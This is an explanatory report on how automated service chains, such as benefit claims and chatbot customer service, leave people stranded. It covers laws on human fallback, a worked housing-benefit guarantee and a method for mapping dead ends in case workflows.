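# Human Fallback and Recovery in Automated Services: When People Are Left Stranded and How to Test for It

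## What an automated service chain is and what it means to be stranded

An automated service chain is a sequence of steps, mostly automated and often run by different organisations, that a person's case must pass through to reach a result. In a benefit claim, for example, one program checks who is applying, another compares the application with other agencies' records, a third works out the entitlement and a fourth sends the money. In some services, an AI agent (a program built on a language model that can hold a conversation and act in other software) also answers the applicant's questions. Many cases go through without any member of staff opening them.

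A fallback is the alternative route, human or automated, that a case takes when the normal route fails. The human desk is the staff who can take over a case, together with the channels, software and powers they need to finish it.

### A suspended housing benefit

Suppose a tenant in Britain receives housing benefit, a payment towards rent that local councils administer. An automated check finds a mismatch between her file and an income record from another agency, and suspends the benefit. Her rent is due in ten days. The income record is wrong and a single payslip would prove it, but her case has to pass through eight components before she gets the money.

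| Component | Its job in the tenant's case | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the person | Gives the reason for the suspension and the way to respond | Council |
| Chat agent | Answers her questions and takes her reply | Software supplier |
| Document store | Receives and keeps the payslip | Software supplier |
| Identity service | Confirms that the person replying is the claimant | National government |
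| Eligibility model | Recalculates the entitlement, then suspends or reinstates | Council's contractor |
| Payment run | Sends the money in a weekly batch | Council |
| Telephone line | Connects her with staff | Call-centre contractor |
| Staff case system | Lets staff read the case and change it | Council |

She needs the telephone line or the staff case system only if something goes wrong. The last payment run before her rent is due is on day nine, so a decision in her favour on day ten comes too late to pay the rent on time.

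Real suspensions follow much the same pattern. According to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Buckinghamshire Council (20 012 429)*, the council suspended a couple's housing benefit in October 2020 after the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the national benefits ministry, notified it of another benefit in the wife's name. The council suspended the claim again in November based on further information from the DWP, and the couple fell behind with their rent. It upheld their complaints in December.

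The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes a much larger case. HMRC, the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Between August and October 2025 it used a match between its claimant records and Home Office travel data to open 23,794 enquiries into people who might have left the country, and it immediately suspended their payments. It later confirmed that 59% of them were eligible. Some had booked a trip and cancelled it. Others had flown out and come back by ferry or rail, which the flight data did not cover. In a pilot, HMRC had identified many such people by first checking its payroll records for current UK employment, but it dropped that check when experienced staff were unavailable and temporary staff replaced them.

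HMRC told the auditors that its staff, not an automated process, decided to suspend. A welfare compliance scheme in Australia is a purer case of automation. Wong and Mitchell report in *Shadows of robodebt as welfare unlawfully cancelled* that it automatically terminated the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful, according to Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under Target Compliance Framework*. Whether a member of staff made the decision matters much less to the person whose money stops than what she can do next and by when.

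### Completion, remedy and the harm deadline

Three terms describe what the tenant is owed and how long there is to deliver it.

- Completion: the person gets what the service was to deliver, or a reasoned refusal with a working way to contest it. The tenant uploads her payslip on day three, the eligibility model reinstates the benefit, and the money leaves on day nine.
- Remedy: repair of the harm a failure caused, through a corrected record, restored money or deadline, or compensation. The tenant misses her rent, and the council then pays the arrears, covers the landlord's late fee and corrects the income record so that next month's check does not suspend her again.
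- Harm deadline: the moment after which a late result no longer prevents serious harm. For the tenant it is day ten.

A remedy can be partial. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that HMRC had reinstated eligible claimants' awards and backdated the payments. That returned the missing money. For other losses, HMRC had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation by April 2026, about £63 each, according to the National Audit Office. HMRC takes the low total as a sign of limited harm, but it could equally reflect how few people applied, since claimants had to show financial loss or distress to qualify.

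The harm deadline depends more on the person's circumstances than on the service. Kensington and Chelsea Council's *Housing Benefit update after the cyber attack* (2026) explains that the London council paid around £10 million of delayed housing benefit in a single payment in early February 2026, covering money owed since 24 November. A tenant with savings or a patient landlord could have waited those ten weeks. Another tenant missing the same payments could have been in court by then, and nothing in the payment file would distinguish the two.

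### Stranded, delayed, refused, or finished with it

A person is stranded when no route they can actually use leads to completion or remedy before the harm deadline. In the tenant's case it might go like this. The identity service rejects her because her surname has changed. The chat agent sends her back to the upload page, which requires the identity check. She gets through on the telephone, but the employee who answers can see the suspension and has no permission to lift it. Day ten passes. (Loops like this one can be found in advance by mapping the chain.)

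Each part of the definition excludes something that looks like a way out. A route has to be usable by the person who needs it. An unemployment benefits system in Colorado, which the White House used as an example in 2022, required applicants to verify their identity with a smartphone and had no human alternative readily available. A route also has to be capable of resolving the problem. After the Home Office replaced a border information system in October 2024, its staff sent 87 correction requests in ten days to a team that could no longer correct the records, though they had good reason to think they were using the right channel, according to the data protection regulator ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026). Border officers got a temporary system for reporting errors a year later.

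The route also has to be fast enough. In 2021 Wandsworth Council in London ended a woman's housing benefit because she had not supplied proof of income and more than a year of benefit calculations. She ran up over £20,000 of rent arrears. By then she could only request an official error review and, if the council refused to change its decision, seek judicial review in court, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Council agrees to pay £19k in housing benefit after unlawful termination*. The Independent's *Council threatens to evict woman after wrongly axing housing benefit* reported that the mother of three had been taken to court over the arrears, and linked the original cut to a DWP algorithm. Cornerstone Barristers' *Local authority agrees to pay £19k in housing benefit* reports that the council conceded its decision was unlawful and awarded her more than £19,000 after her lawyers served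 draft grounds for judicial review. The route worked, with legal aid, but she was still stranded because the money came years after the rent was due.

Delay is milder than being stranded. Suppose the document store goes down for three days and the tenant's payslip gets in on day six. She has a bad week, but the money still leaves on day nine. The cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) on 26 November 2026 so far seems to have caused only delay for most people. The department took some online services offline, but its *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* (2026) said that regular payments would go out as normal. Citizens Advice's *If you've been affected by the DWP cyber attack* directs people to telephone lines with extra staff and explains that most new claims can be backdated. Claims for three disability benefits cannot be backdated, and people have to make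 them by telephone while the online service is down. Anyone who needs one of these benefits and cannot get through loses money for good, which makes them stranded rather than delayed.

A refusal can count as completion. If the tenant really has started a better-paid job, the council may stop the benefit, give her the figures it relied on and offer a review by someone able to reverse the decision. But the refusal does not count as completion if she never learns of it. In *Birmingham City Council (25 022 969)* (2026), the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman summarises a complaint from a claimant who said the council had failed to notify her when it cancelled her housing benefit claim, and that she was in arrears as a result. The ombudsman did not investigate further because the council had already provided a suitable remedy for the injustice its delays had caused.

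Giving up is the hardest of these to classify. Suppose the tenant is moving in with her sister next week. She knows how to restore the benefit in ten minutes but decides not to bother. She has made a choice, and the service has not failed her. Now suppose she stops after four calls and a long form, with the rent still unpaid. Both cases leave the same record: a claim, a request for evidence and no reply.

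HMRC's process shows how easily the two can look the same. It terminated Child Benefit for claimants who did not reply within a month, and in the 2025 exercise the letter to anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area ran to 14 pages with more than 70 questions. A family that had emigrated and an eligible family that could not complete the form would both have had their award terminated. *'I just wanted to give up'* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) describes Marie Noon, a Michigan woman who was eligible for Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. The state denied her coverage in 2025 because of an error in its benefits system, and reversed the denial only after months of pushback. A less persistent person in the same position would probably have dropped out, and the records would show an abandoned case.

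There is no exact amount of effort at which a route becomes unusable. It seems safer to treat a person's silence as unexplained until someone has tried to reach them. HMRC moved toward this in March 2026, when it restarted its checks with follow-up calls and texts.

### Why rare failures matter in a chain

Every operator in the tenant's chain could report good figures while the chain as a whole fails many people. If there are eight steps and each succeeds for 98% of the people who reach it, about 85% (0.98⁸) get through all eight. The other 15% hit a failure somewhere, although no team sees a failure rate above 2%.

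If recovery, by whatever route, catches 90% of those failures, about 1.5% of everyone who entered (a tenth of the 15%) is still left over, or roughly 1,500 people in 100,000. With n steps, a success rate p at each step and a recovery rate r, the share of people who fail and are not recovered is (1 − pⁿ) × (1 − r).

By this formula, raising all eight steps from 98% to 99%, which could require work at several organisations, cuts the number of people left stranded from about 1,500 to about 770. Improving only the fallback, so that recovery rises from 90% to 95%, has about the same effect, cutting the number to about 750.

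The 85% is fairly solid, since it follows directly from the step rates. The 90% is less reliable because it assumes that the fallback works as well during a failure as on an ordinary day. But the fallback often shares parts with the normal route. For example, if the tenant's telephone line uses the same identity service as the upload page, one outage disables both. If a fifth of all failures have a shared cause like this, recovery drops from 90% to 72%, and the number left over rises from 1,500 to about 4,200.

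Failures also tend to affect some groups more than others, which an average success rate can hide. According to figures Marks gave in September 2026, 744 of the 826 Child Benefit claimants in Northern Ireland who received an enquiry turned out to be eligible. That is 90%, compared with about 61% of all closed cases. People there could fly out of the UK and return over the land border from Ireland, so the flight data showed a departure but no return.

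A recovery rate also means little without a date. The National Audit Office found that HMRC had completed enquiries by mid-November 2025 for 76% of the claimants it had confirmed as eligible by April 2026, and for 93% by the end of December. The 93% rate is relevant to a family that could manage until the new year, but for one whose savings ran out in mid-November the relevant rate is 76%, when over 3,000 families still had incomplete enquiries. By late July 2026, HMRC had confirmed around 300 more people as eligible.

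### The human fallback as an entitlement

The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a white paper from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sets out five principles for automated systems. Under the fifth, "Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback", people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favour of a human alternative, where appropriate. They should also have timely human consideration and remedy, through a fallback and escalation process, when a system fails, produces an error or has effects they want to contest.

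The Office said such a process should be proportionate to what is at stake, easy to find and use, not much more burdensome than the automated route, and fair in its outcomes. The organisation should train its staff and maintain the process for as long as the automated system is in use. Two of the requirements bear directly on the tenant. In time-critical systems, which by the Office's definition include those that can withhold wages or cause immediate financial penalties, human help should be available immediately or, where possible, before the harm occurs. The fallback should also be effective, which means that when a person overrules the automated decision, the new decision has to take effect in every component of the system and the organisation has to undo the consequences of the old one. By that standard, an employee who agrees with the tenant but cannot get the payment run to send her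 money has not provided a fallback. The Office also wanted public reporting, including average and maximum waiting times.

None of this was ever binding. The white paper carries a disclaimer that it is not US government policy and creates no enforceable right. The White House page with the fifth principle is now archived under a banner calling it historical material "frozen in time". Enforceable duties have to come from elsewhere, such as the California rule described in PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). From 1 January 2027, that rule requires businesses to try to connect a customer with a person within 15 minutes or call back.

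## Decide what the service must guarantee

A guarantee is a written statement of what the service will deliver to each person, by when, and who is responsible. Designers and testers need it before they start, because without it they cannot tell whether a fallback has worked. A team that measures only waiting times will record a success if the tenant reaches a member of staff in four minutes but still misses her rent payment.

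The guarantee must specify which outcomes count, how long a user can wait, what happens outside office hours, and who is responsible for a case while it is between organisations. For some services, the law already specifies part of this. Most legal minimums concern contact with human staff or review of a decision, and few set a deadline for giving the user a result.

### California's 15-minute rule

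The California rule is a state law, AB 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) gives the text that became law on 28 September 2026. The act applies from 1 January 2027 to businesses with more than $500 million in national gross annual revenue. It does not apply to public bodies, so a Californian in the tenant's position could not use it against a benefits office. A covered business has three main duties.

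- During its regular business hours, it must let customers ask for a human agent on every customer service channel, through ordinary commands, menu choices or spoken requests.
- It must make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes of the request or to give a specific appointment within one business day. Pharmacies can instead return the call within one business hour.
- Once the customer is connected, it must make a good-faith effort to keep any single hold under 15 minutes and all holds together under an hour.

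The 15-minute limit does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. Regular business hours are the hours when the business normally runs customer service, so a customer whose account locks on a Friday evening may have no right to reach a person until Monday.

A business meets the good-faith test if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed and intended to achieve compliance, so a 40-minute wait is not necessarily a violation. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. Only a public prosecutor, not a customer, can bring a case. The state senate's appropriations committee expected enforcement to cost the California Department of Justice at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year if it pursued cases, and probably nothing if it did not.

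Hospitals are exempt when they communicate about health care, including appointments, billing, insurance and prior authorisation (an insurer's advance approval of treatment). This excludes many of the cases in which a late answer does the most damage. *Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly* (2026), a press release from the office of the bill's author, Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, itself lists medication and health care services among the things that customer service delays put at risk. Credit-reporting agencies are also exempt, as are telephone and water services that comply with the state's utility rules.

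### Outages and powerless agents

AB 1609 has two weaknesses that matter for fallback design. It excuses businesses that cannot comply because of unforeseen circumstances beyond their reasonable control, and it also excuses those that cannot comply because of "extraordinary or emergency situations", such as information technology and telecommunications outages.

In a letter to a senate committee, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies had asked for a similar provision, with outages named as examples of unforeseen circumstances beyond a business's control (CalChamber, 2026). The final text puts outages under the second excuse, which doesn't mention foresight or control. Taken literally, that excuse would cover a company whose own faulty software update took down both its chatbot and its telephone line. A court might decide that such an outage is not "extraordinary", but the company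 could argue that it is.

Some excuse for outages is defensible, since a fine does not reconnect a telephone line, but an outage is also when the most people need the fallback at once. In the earlier calculation, the number of people left over nearly tripled when a fifth of failures disabled both the normal route and the fallback, and the law is most likely to excuse these failures. A narrower clause could have suspended the 15-minute limit during an outage but still required a callback within a business day of service returning.

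The other weakness is the definition of an agent. CalChamber asked legislators whether connection to any live representative would satisfy the 15-minute limit, or only connection to someone able to resolve the issue. The enacted law defines an agent as a natural person who provides customer service or support as an employee, contractor or representative of the business, and does not require that person to be able to resolve the issue. The cap on total hold time also covers escalation queues, which should discourage endless transfers, but a business can comply by connecting the customer to someone who can only apologize. The tenant reached an employee like this, who could see her suspension but could not lift it.

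### The dispute over time limits

Business groups objected mainly to the bill's time limits. CalChamber argued that rigid limits push agents to hurry, which causes mistakes and security lapses, and make it harder to put urgent calls ahead of routine ones. It also warned that without call-backs and other deferred options, businesses would be "forced to staff for peak demand conditions at all times". It wanted up to 48 hours for those options. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), Internet Works, a lobby group for mid-sized technology companies, objected that the limits would lead agents to value speed over solving the customer's problem.

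Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) responded to an earlier version of the bill, which set a five-minute limit. According to GovTech's *California Lawmakers Consider 15-Minute Mandate for Reaching a Live Agent*, Zbur raised the limit to 15 minutes after pushback from lobbyists, who at one point asked for an hour. He refused to go further because he wanted people calling on their lunch hour to be able to finish the call within it. He also pointed to the bill's allowance for disasters, when many people call at once.

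The Communications Workers of America, which sponsored the bill, argued that chatbot loops and dropped calls can put people's health, employment and basic needs at risk. The union also said openly that it wanted to protect its members' jobs.

Offering appointments answers most of the staffing objection, because a business can move calls from its busiest hour to the next day. It also partly answers the objection about urgent calls, because a business can connect a customer with a frozen account immediately and offer an appointment to one with a question about delivery. The worry about speed is sound, but it is a reason to measure results as well as waiting times. Agents have much less to gain from a short call if their manager checks whether the problem was solved.

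Fifteen minutes was a compromise between five and sixty, and nobody seems to have based it on how long a customer can wait before coming to harm. It also does not match how long customers say they will wait. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted a company's survey of 594 consumers in which 81% would rather wait at least a minute for a person than use an AI assistant immediately. Only 16% of that group would wait 11 minutes or more. Customers' willingness to wait is also a poor guide to harm. The tenant could wait an hour on the telephone without lasting damage if the call restored her benefit, but even a two-minute wait would not help her if the call failed to restore it.

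### New York City's proposal

New York City may go further than California in regulating the conversation itself. On 20 October 2026 its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule for customer service systems in which technology does all or substantially all of the communicating. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that companies would have to disclose the automation, offer the option of a person, provide help in a "reasonable and timely manner" and stop sending people back to menus that do not answer their question. The rule would apply to any company doing business in the city, with no revenue threshold mentioned. Penalties would be $525 for the first violation, $1,050 for the second and $3,500 for each later one. The rule would cover telephone menus as well as chatbots, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City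 proposes rules for automated customer service*.

Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, a commentary on the proposal, describes two further provisions. If a business gave customers none of the listed ways to reach a person, the city would presume that it was acting deceptively and unconscionably, and the business would have to prove otherwise. Businesses would also have to count interactions with customers who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. This count is useful because someone who comes back within three days probably did not get what they needed the first time. However, the required logs would record only whether a customer reached a person, not whether that person corrected the charge.

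The proposal is not yet binding. The department scheduled a public hearing for 19 November. Its commissioner, Samuel Levine, said the start date would depend on how many comments arrived and that companies would then get a transition period. The city called the rule the first of its kind in the country, although AB 1609 had become law three weeks earlier.

### Rights to human contact and review in Europe

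EU law gives consumers a right to human contact in one sector, financial services sold at a distance. Directive 2023/2673, which has applied since 19 June 2026, created this right by adding Article 16d to the Consumer Rights Directive. If a seller of loans, insurance or similar products uses online tools such as chatbots, the consumer can request and obtain human intervention before signing the contract, and "in justified cases" afterwards. The article is mainly about having the product explained. It sets no deadline for this intervention and leaves open whether a blocked payment is a justified case. In November 2025, EU negotiators also agreed on a payment services regulation under which customers should be able to reach human support and not only a chatbot.

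Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies in every sector. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

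In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders used to accept or reject applicants. An organisation therefore cannot always avoid Article 22 by leaving the last step to another.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of the article with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026. Organisations can now make significant decisions by automated means alone in most circumstances, with tighter limits where the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records. But they must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

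If the council's software suspended the tenant's benefit by itself, she should have all four safeguards. They do not apply if a member of staff had "meaningful" involvement in the decision. HMRC says that staff made the decisions in its Child Benefit suspensions. On that account, the safeguards would not cover those cases, however little time staff spent on each one.

Timing is the bigger problem for her. Under the EU regulation, an organisation normally has a month to respond to a request, and the new British article on safeguards doesn't specify a number of days for the human review. A council could comply with these articles and still leave her stranded when her rent comes due in ten days.

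### Impact tolerance as a way to set the limit

Britain's financial regulators have a method for setting time limits on disruption based on the harm it could cause. Under rules that took effect in March 2022, banks, insurers, payment firms and some others must identify their important business services, meaning services to outside users that could cause intolerable harm if disrupted. For each service, the firm sets an impact tolerance, which is the maximum disruption that could occur before causing that harm. The tolerance must include a length of time and can include other measures, such as the number of customers affected or the value of delayed payments.

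The Financial Conduct Authority distinguishes inconvenience from intolerable harm, which customers cannot easily recover from, for instance because the firm could not put them back in the financial position they should have been in. This is close to a harm deadline. The tolerance is an outer limit, and a firm should normally recover well before it.

A firm sets and uses a tolerance in roughly this order.

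1. It chooses the service from the customer's side. "Paying claims" is a service, while a database is only something the service depends on.
2. It works out who would be harmed by an interruption, how, and after how long, with attention to customers who are more vulnerable than most.
3. It sets the tolerance at the point where the harm would become intolerable.
4. It maps the people, processes, technology, premises and information that the service needs, including those that suppliers provide.
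5. It tests whether it could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios, and fixes what the tests expose.

The fifth step is a legal duty. The firm assumes the disruption has already happened and checks whether it could restore the service in time, which avoids a long argument about how likely the disruption was. The scenarios should vary in kind, severity and duration. The regulator's suggestions include corrupted data, missing key staff, lost technology and a failed supplier. Since 31 March 2025, the rules have required firms to be able to stay within their tolerances, and firms remain responsible when a supplier runs part of the service. The board must approve a written self-assessment.

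British banks must therefore prepare for outages, whereas under AB 1609 an outage can be a reason not to comply. The British rules allow a firm to identify scenarios so extreme that it could not stay within its tolerance, but it must still do the testing and explain the result.

A council using this method needs to keep the impact tolerance and add a rule tied to each person's harm deadline, because the tolerance describes an interruption to the whole service and harm deadlines differ from person to person.

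### The tenant's guarantee

Suppose the council suspends the benefit on a Tuesday. The rent is due on Friday of the following week, and the last payment run that can cover it is at noon on the Thursday, day nine. The council can find its time limit by working backwards from that run.

Staff have to decide by the end of Wednesday, day eight. They need one working day with the payslip, so it has to arrive by the end of Tuesday. If the tenant may have to wait one working day to speak to someone who can take the payslip, she has to ask for help by the end of Monday, day six. The limit from her request to a decision is therefore two working days.

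The limit should fit the tenant who asks on day six, because she has no time to spare. Someone who sends her payslip on day three, a Friday, could cope with an outage lasting all of the following Monday and Tuesday. If the council tested only with early applicants like her, it would greatly overestimate how robust its service is.

The council's guarantee could then read as follows.

1. **Outcome.** The council will reinstate the benefit and pay it, or refuse in writing. A refusal will give the figures and records the council used and offer a review by an officer who can reverse it.
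2. **Time.** The council will decide within two working days of the tenant's request for help, and in any case before the last payment run ahead of her rent date.
3. **Default.** If the council has not decided by then, it will make one payment at the old rate and settle any overpayment later.
4. **Contact.** In office hours, the tenant can speak to a person within 15 minutes or choose a call-back by the end of the next working day. That person can lift the suspension, or will stay with the case until someone who can has taken it.
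5. **Outside office hours.** The tenant can ask for help at any hour, and the council will record when she did. If her rent is due before the desk has had a working day to act, an on-call officer can order a same-day payment.
6. **Ownership.** One named council officer owns the case from the suspension to the result, including while another organisation holds part of it. The officer does the chasing.
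7. **Outages.** All of this applies when systems fail, including systems that suppliers run.
8. **Breach.** If the council misses a limit, it will pay what it owes, cover resulting charges such as a late fee, and correct the record without waiting for a claim.

The fourth clause lets the tenant choose whether to get a call-back. AB 1609 does not guarantee that choice. An earlier version of the bill would have given it to customers, along with an estimate of the wait, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026). The enacted law lets the business decide. This matters to someone who shares a telephone or cannot take calls at work.

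A finance director will object to the third clause because it pays some people who are not entitled. If the council suspends 1,000 claims and 50 are still undecided at the deadline, paying £150 once on each would cost £7,500. HMRC confirmed 59% of its suspended Child Benefit claimants as eligible. At that rate, about £3,100 of the £7,500 would go to people without a confirmed entitlement, and the council could recover some of it. The share may be quite different for housing benefit, and some people would learn to stall, which is why the clause allows only one payment. The council's lawyers would have to confirm that it may pay before it has finished checking. Still, the cost is small compared with the £19,000 that Wandsworth paid in a single case, and the clause gives the council a reason to decide on time.

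The second clause depends on the date the rent is due, which the council may not know, so the council should ask for it in the suspension notice. Staff can then check whether the council kept its promise by comparing two dates in the case record, without having to judge whether the service was "reasonable" or "timely".

Ownership is harder, because the wrong income record belongs to another agency and the council cannot correct it. Council officers need authority to decide based on the payslip while the record is still wrong. The repair times in suppliers' contracts must also fit within the limit. Suppose the contractor that runs the eligibility model has two working days to repair it, and the national identity service has not committed to any repair time. A single fault at the contractor could use up the entire two days. The council can renegotiate, or give its staff a way to identify the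 tenant, work out her entitlement and pay her without either system.

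## Map the chain and find the dead ends

The council has promised the tenant a decision within two working days, even when its suppliers' systems fail. Whether it can keep that promise depends partly on how the chain is laid out, which it can check on paper before it tests anything. To do this, it needs a map of every position a case can be in and every move between them. A dead end is a position from which no series of moves leads to an acceptable ending.

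### The procedure

1. List every position a case can be in. A position describes where the case is and what it is waiting for. Staff manuals give the positions that someone designed, and the status codes and logs in the case system usually reveal a few more.
2. Draw every move out of each position. Note who makes the move and what it requires, such as a login, a document or a permission.
3. Mark the acceptable endings, which are completion and remedy. "Case closed" does not count unless the person got one of them.
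4. Work backwards. Mark every position that has a move into a marked position, and repeat until a round adds nothing.
5. Flag every position that is still unmarked. These are the dead ends.
6. Put a time on each move, and flag every position whose fastest exit comes after the harm deadline.

Suppose the tenant has changed her phone number since she first claimed. To upload her payslip, she must pass an identity check, but the identity service sends a one-time code to her old number, which she can no longer use. She calls the human desk, and the employee asks her for the same code. Her part of the chain has ten positions.

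| Position | Moves out of it | What the move requires |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended | In chat, or on the phone | The notice |
| In chat | Identity check | Nothing more |
| Identity check | Payslip received | The code |
| | Locked out | Three failed attempts |
| Locked out | In chat, or on the phone | Nothing more |
| | Closed for no reply | A month without a payslip |
| On the phone | Identity check | Nothing more |
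| Closed for no reply | Identity check | A request to reopen the claim |
| Payslip received | Reinstated, or refused with reasons | One working day for a decision |
| Reinstated | Paid | The weekly payment run |
| Paid | None (acceptable ending) | |
| Refused with reasons | None (acceptable ending) | |

For a claimant whose number is up to date, the backward pass shows that all ten positions have a way out. It starts from "paid" and "refused with reasons". The first round marks "reinstated" and "payslip received", and the second marks "identity check". The third marks "in chat", "on the phone" and "closed for no reply", which all lead to the identity check. The fourth marks the last two, "suspended" and "locked out".

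The tenant cannot enter the code, so her map lacks the move from "identity check" to "payslip received". The first round still marks "reinstated" and "payslip received", but the second adds nothing. The other six positions, including the one where she starts, are dead ends. She can keep going from the chat to the identity check to the telephone without ever being reinstated.

The map also shows that a small change would free her. If desk staff could confirm her identity another way and take the payslip themselves, "on the phone" would lead to "payslip received", and another backward pass would mark all six positions. The default payment in the council's guarantee would also help, because it adds a move to "paid" that requires nothing from her. But the council makes that payment only once, so a month later she would be in the same dead end.

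### Adding the clock

Suppose the identity service instead lets anyone who has lost their phone ask for a code by post, which takes five working days. Every position now has a way out, so a team that stopped at step five would consider the problem solved.

Step six is also easiest to do backwards, by working out the latest moment a case can be in each position and still finish in time. Under the timetable behind the council's guarantee, the payslip has to arrive by the end of day seven. A posted code will arrive by then only if the tenant asks for it on day zero, the day of the suspension.

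If the suspension notice also comes by post and reaches her on day two, she is already too late. Her code arrives on day nine, the council decides on day ten, and the next payment run is on day sixteen. With the desk repair, she can ask as late as day six.

In general, let L(s) be the latest safe moment for position s. For an acceptable ending, L(s) is the harm deadline, or the last payment run before that deadline. For any other position, L(s) is the latest time a case can leave s, by any available move, and still reach the next position t by L(t). If a move takes a fixed time d, the latest departure for that move is L(t) − d. Payment runs follow a timetable, so for them the calendar matters more than the average duration. Position s needs a flag if a case could arrive there after L(s).

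The times should come from slow cases. If the posted code takes five working days on average, many people will wait six or seven, so it is safer to use the time within which 95% of codes arrive.

### The option to complete

The backward pass is a simple version of a check that computer scientists apply to business processes. Wil van der Aalst, a Dutch computer scientist, models a procedure as a workflow net, a diagram with one starting place, one finishing place and steps in between. Tokens move through the diagram to show how far a case has got. In *Markings in Perpetual Free-Choice Nets Are Fully Characterized by Their Enabled Transitions* (2018), he describes what it takes for such a net to be "sound". There are three conditions, which go by these names in *Incentive Alignment of Business Processes* (2020):

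- Option to complete: whatever state a case gets into, it can still reach the end.
- Proper completion: once a case reaches the end, no part of it is still running elsewhere. The council would break this condition if it reinstated the tenant's benefit while a contractor went on chasing her for an overpayment.
- No dead transitions: every step is one that some case can actually take. A review form breaks this condition if it demands a reference number that the council never issues.

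*Deciding Reachability and the Covering Problem with Diagnostics* (2026) gives the first condition in symbols:

∀M ∈ R(N, [i]) : [o] ∈ R(N, M)

Here N is the net, [i] is the state with a single token at the start, [o] is the state with a single token at the end, and R(N, M) is the set of states a case can reach from state M. Step four of the procedure checks the same thing. The tenant's map has two acceptable endings while a workflow net has one, but connecting both endings to a final "finished" place removes the difference.

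A tidy diagram does not guarantee any of this. In a workflow net, a formal kind of process diagram, every element lies on some path from start to finish, but *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) points out that the net can still deadlock. For example, the payment step might wait for confirmation from both the identity service and the benefits ministry, when an earlier step sends each case to only one of them. Every case would then stall at payment, even though the diagram shows a path through to the finish.

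### Moves that exist only on paper

The tenant is stranded even though the general map of her chain has the option to complete, since all ten positions have a way out. A workflow net describes which steps can follow which and treats all tokens alike, so if one claimant can enter the code, the net allows every claimant to enter it. It does not include whether this claimant still has the phone.

One remedy is to redraw the map for particular kinds of people. The council could begin with someone who has changed their number, someone who has changed their surname, someone with no smartphone, someone with no fixed address, someone who relies on a relative to deal with the council, and someone who speaks little English. For each one, it deletes the moves that person cannot make and repeats the backward pass. That takes six passes, and fifteen more cover every pair. (The same method works for components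 that fail together, once the council has chosen which combinations to try.)

The council will miss some people when it draws up that list. A stricter marking rule catches many of the same problems without a list. When the person chooses the next move, the position gets a mark if at least one move leads to a marked position. When something outside her control decides what happens next, the position gets a mark only if every possible result leads to a marked position.

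Under this rule, "identity check" needs a mark on "locked out" as well as on "payslip received". But "locked out" leads only to the chat, the telephone and a closed claim, which all lead back to the identity check. None of them can get a mark before the others do, so the rule finds the same six dead ends without anyone having to think of a changed phone number. The rule is sometimes too cautious. It would also flag a check that fails once because of a weak signal and works a minute later, so someone has to judge which flagged positions matter.

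Some moves also depend on another organisation, and soundness depends on the assumption that it will make them. *Incentive Alignment of Business Processes* proves that soundness is the special case of aligned incentives in which a single party carries out every step. The tenant's chain has several operators, and the agency with the wrong income record may have little reason to correct it by Wednesday. The council should mark such a move as reliable only if the agency has committed to a time.

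### Seven conditions and their signs in the records

The map can miss dead ends if its list of moves is incomplete, so the council also needs to look for stranded people in its records. Seven conditions come up repeatedly.

| Condition | What it looks like on the map | Sign in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | The moves lead back to a position the case has already been in | The same person goes through the same step three or more times and the case status does not change |
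| Wait for an event that never comes | The only exit depends on something nobody has started | A promised action has no matching entry in the next system |
| Case dropped between organisations | One operator's exit leads to no other operator's entrance | One organisation logs "referred" and the other logs no arrival |
| Identity lock | Every exit, including the desk, requires the same proof | Failed checks with no later success by any route, and calls that end at the security questions |
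| Expired deadline | The exit closes before the case gets there | "Out of time" rejections for people who first made contact in time |
| Staff without authority | The desk has no move into a marked position | Calls logged as "resolved", then another call and no change to the case |
| Person never told | The exit requires a reply to a notice the person did not get | Returned post, or a first contact that comes after the harm |

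These signs are reasons to look at a case, but none proves that someone is stranded. A claimant who calls three times may just be anxious. A case can also show several conditions at once. The tenant, for example, is in a loop because of an identity lock, and the employee on the phone has no authority to get around it.

### Loops and endless waits

*Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes "doom loops", in which a chatbot repeats unhelpful answers and offers no way to reach a person. The report draws on complaints from bank and credit card customers. One customer had a card payment due that day and could not find anyone to take it. The virtual assistant kept sending the customer in circles, and the customer expected a late fee and a mark on their credit record. Another had received a debt collection notice for money they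 said they did not owe. The chat told them to log in, but they had no account.

The CFPB blamed these loops mainly on the limits of the chatbots, many of which followed menus or matched keywords. Today's AI agents understand far more of what a customer tells them, but that doesn't help the tenant if all the agent can do is send her to the identity check.

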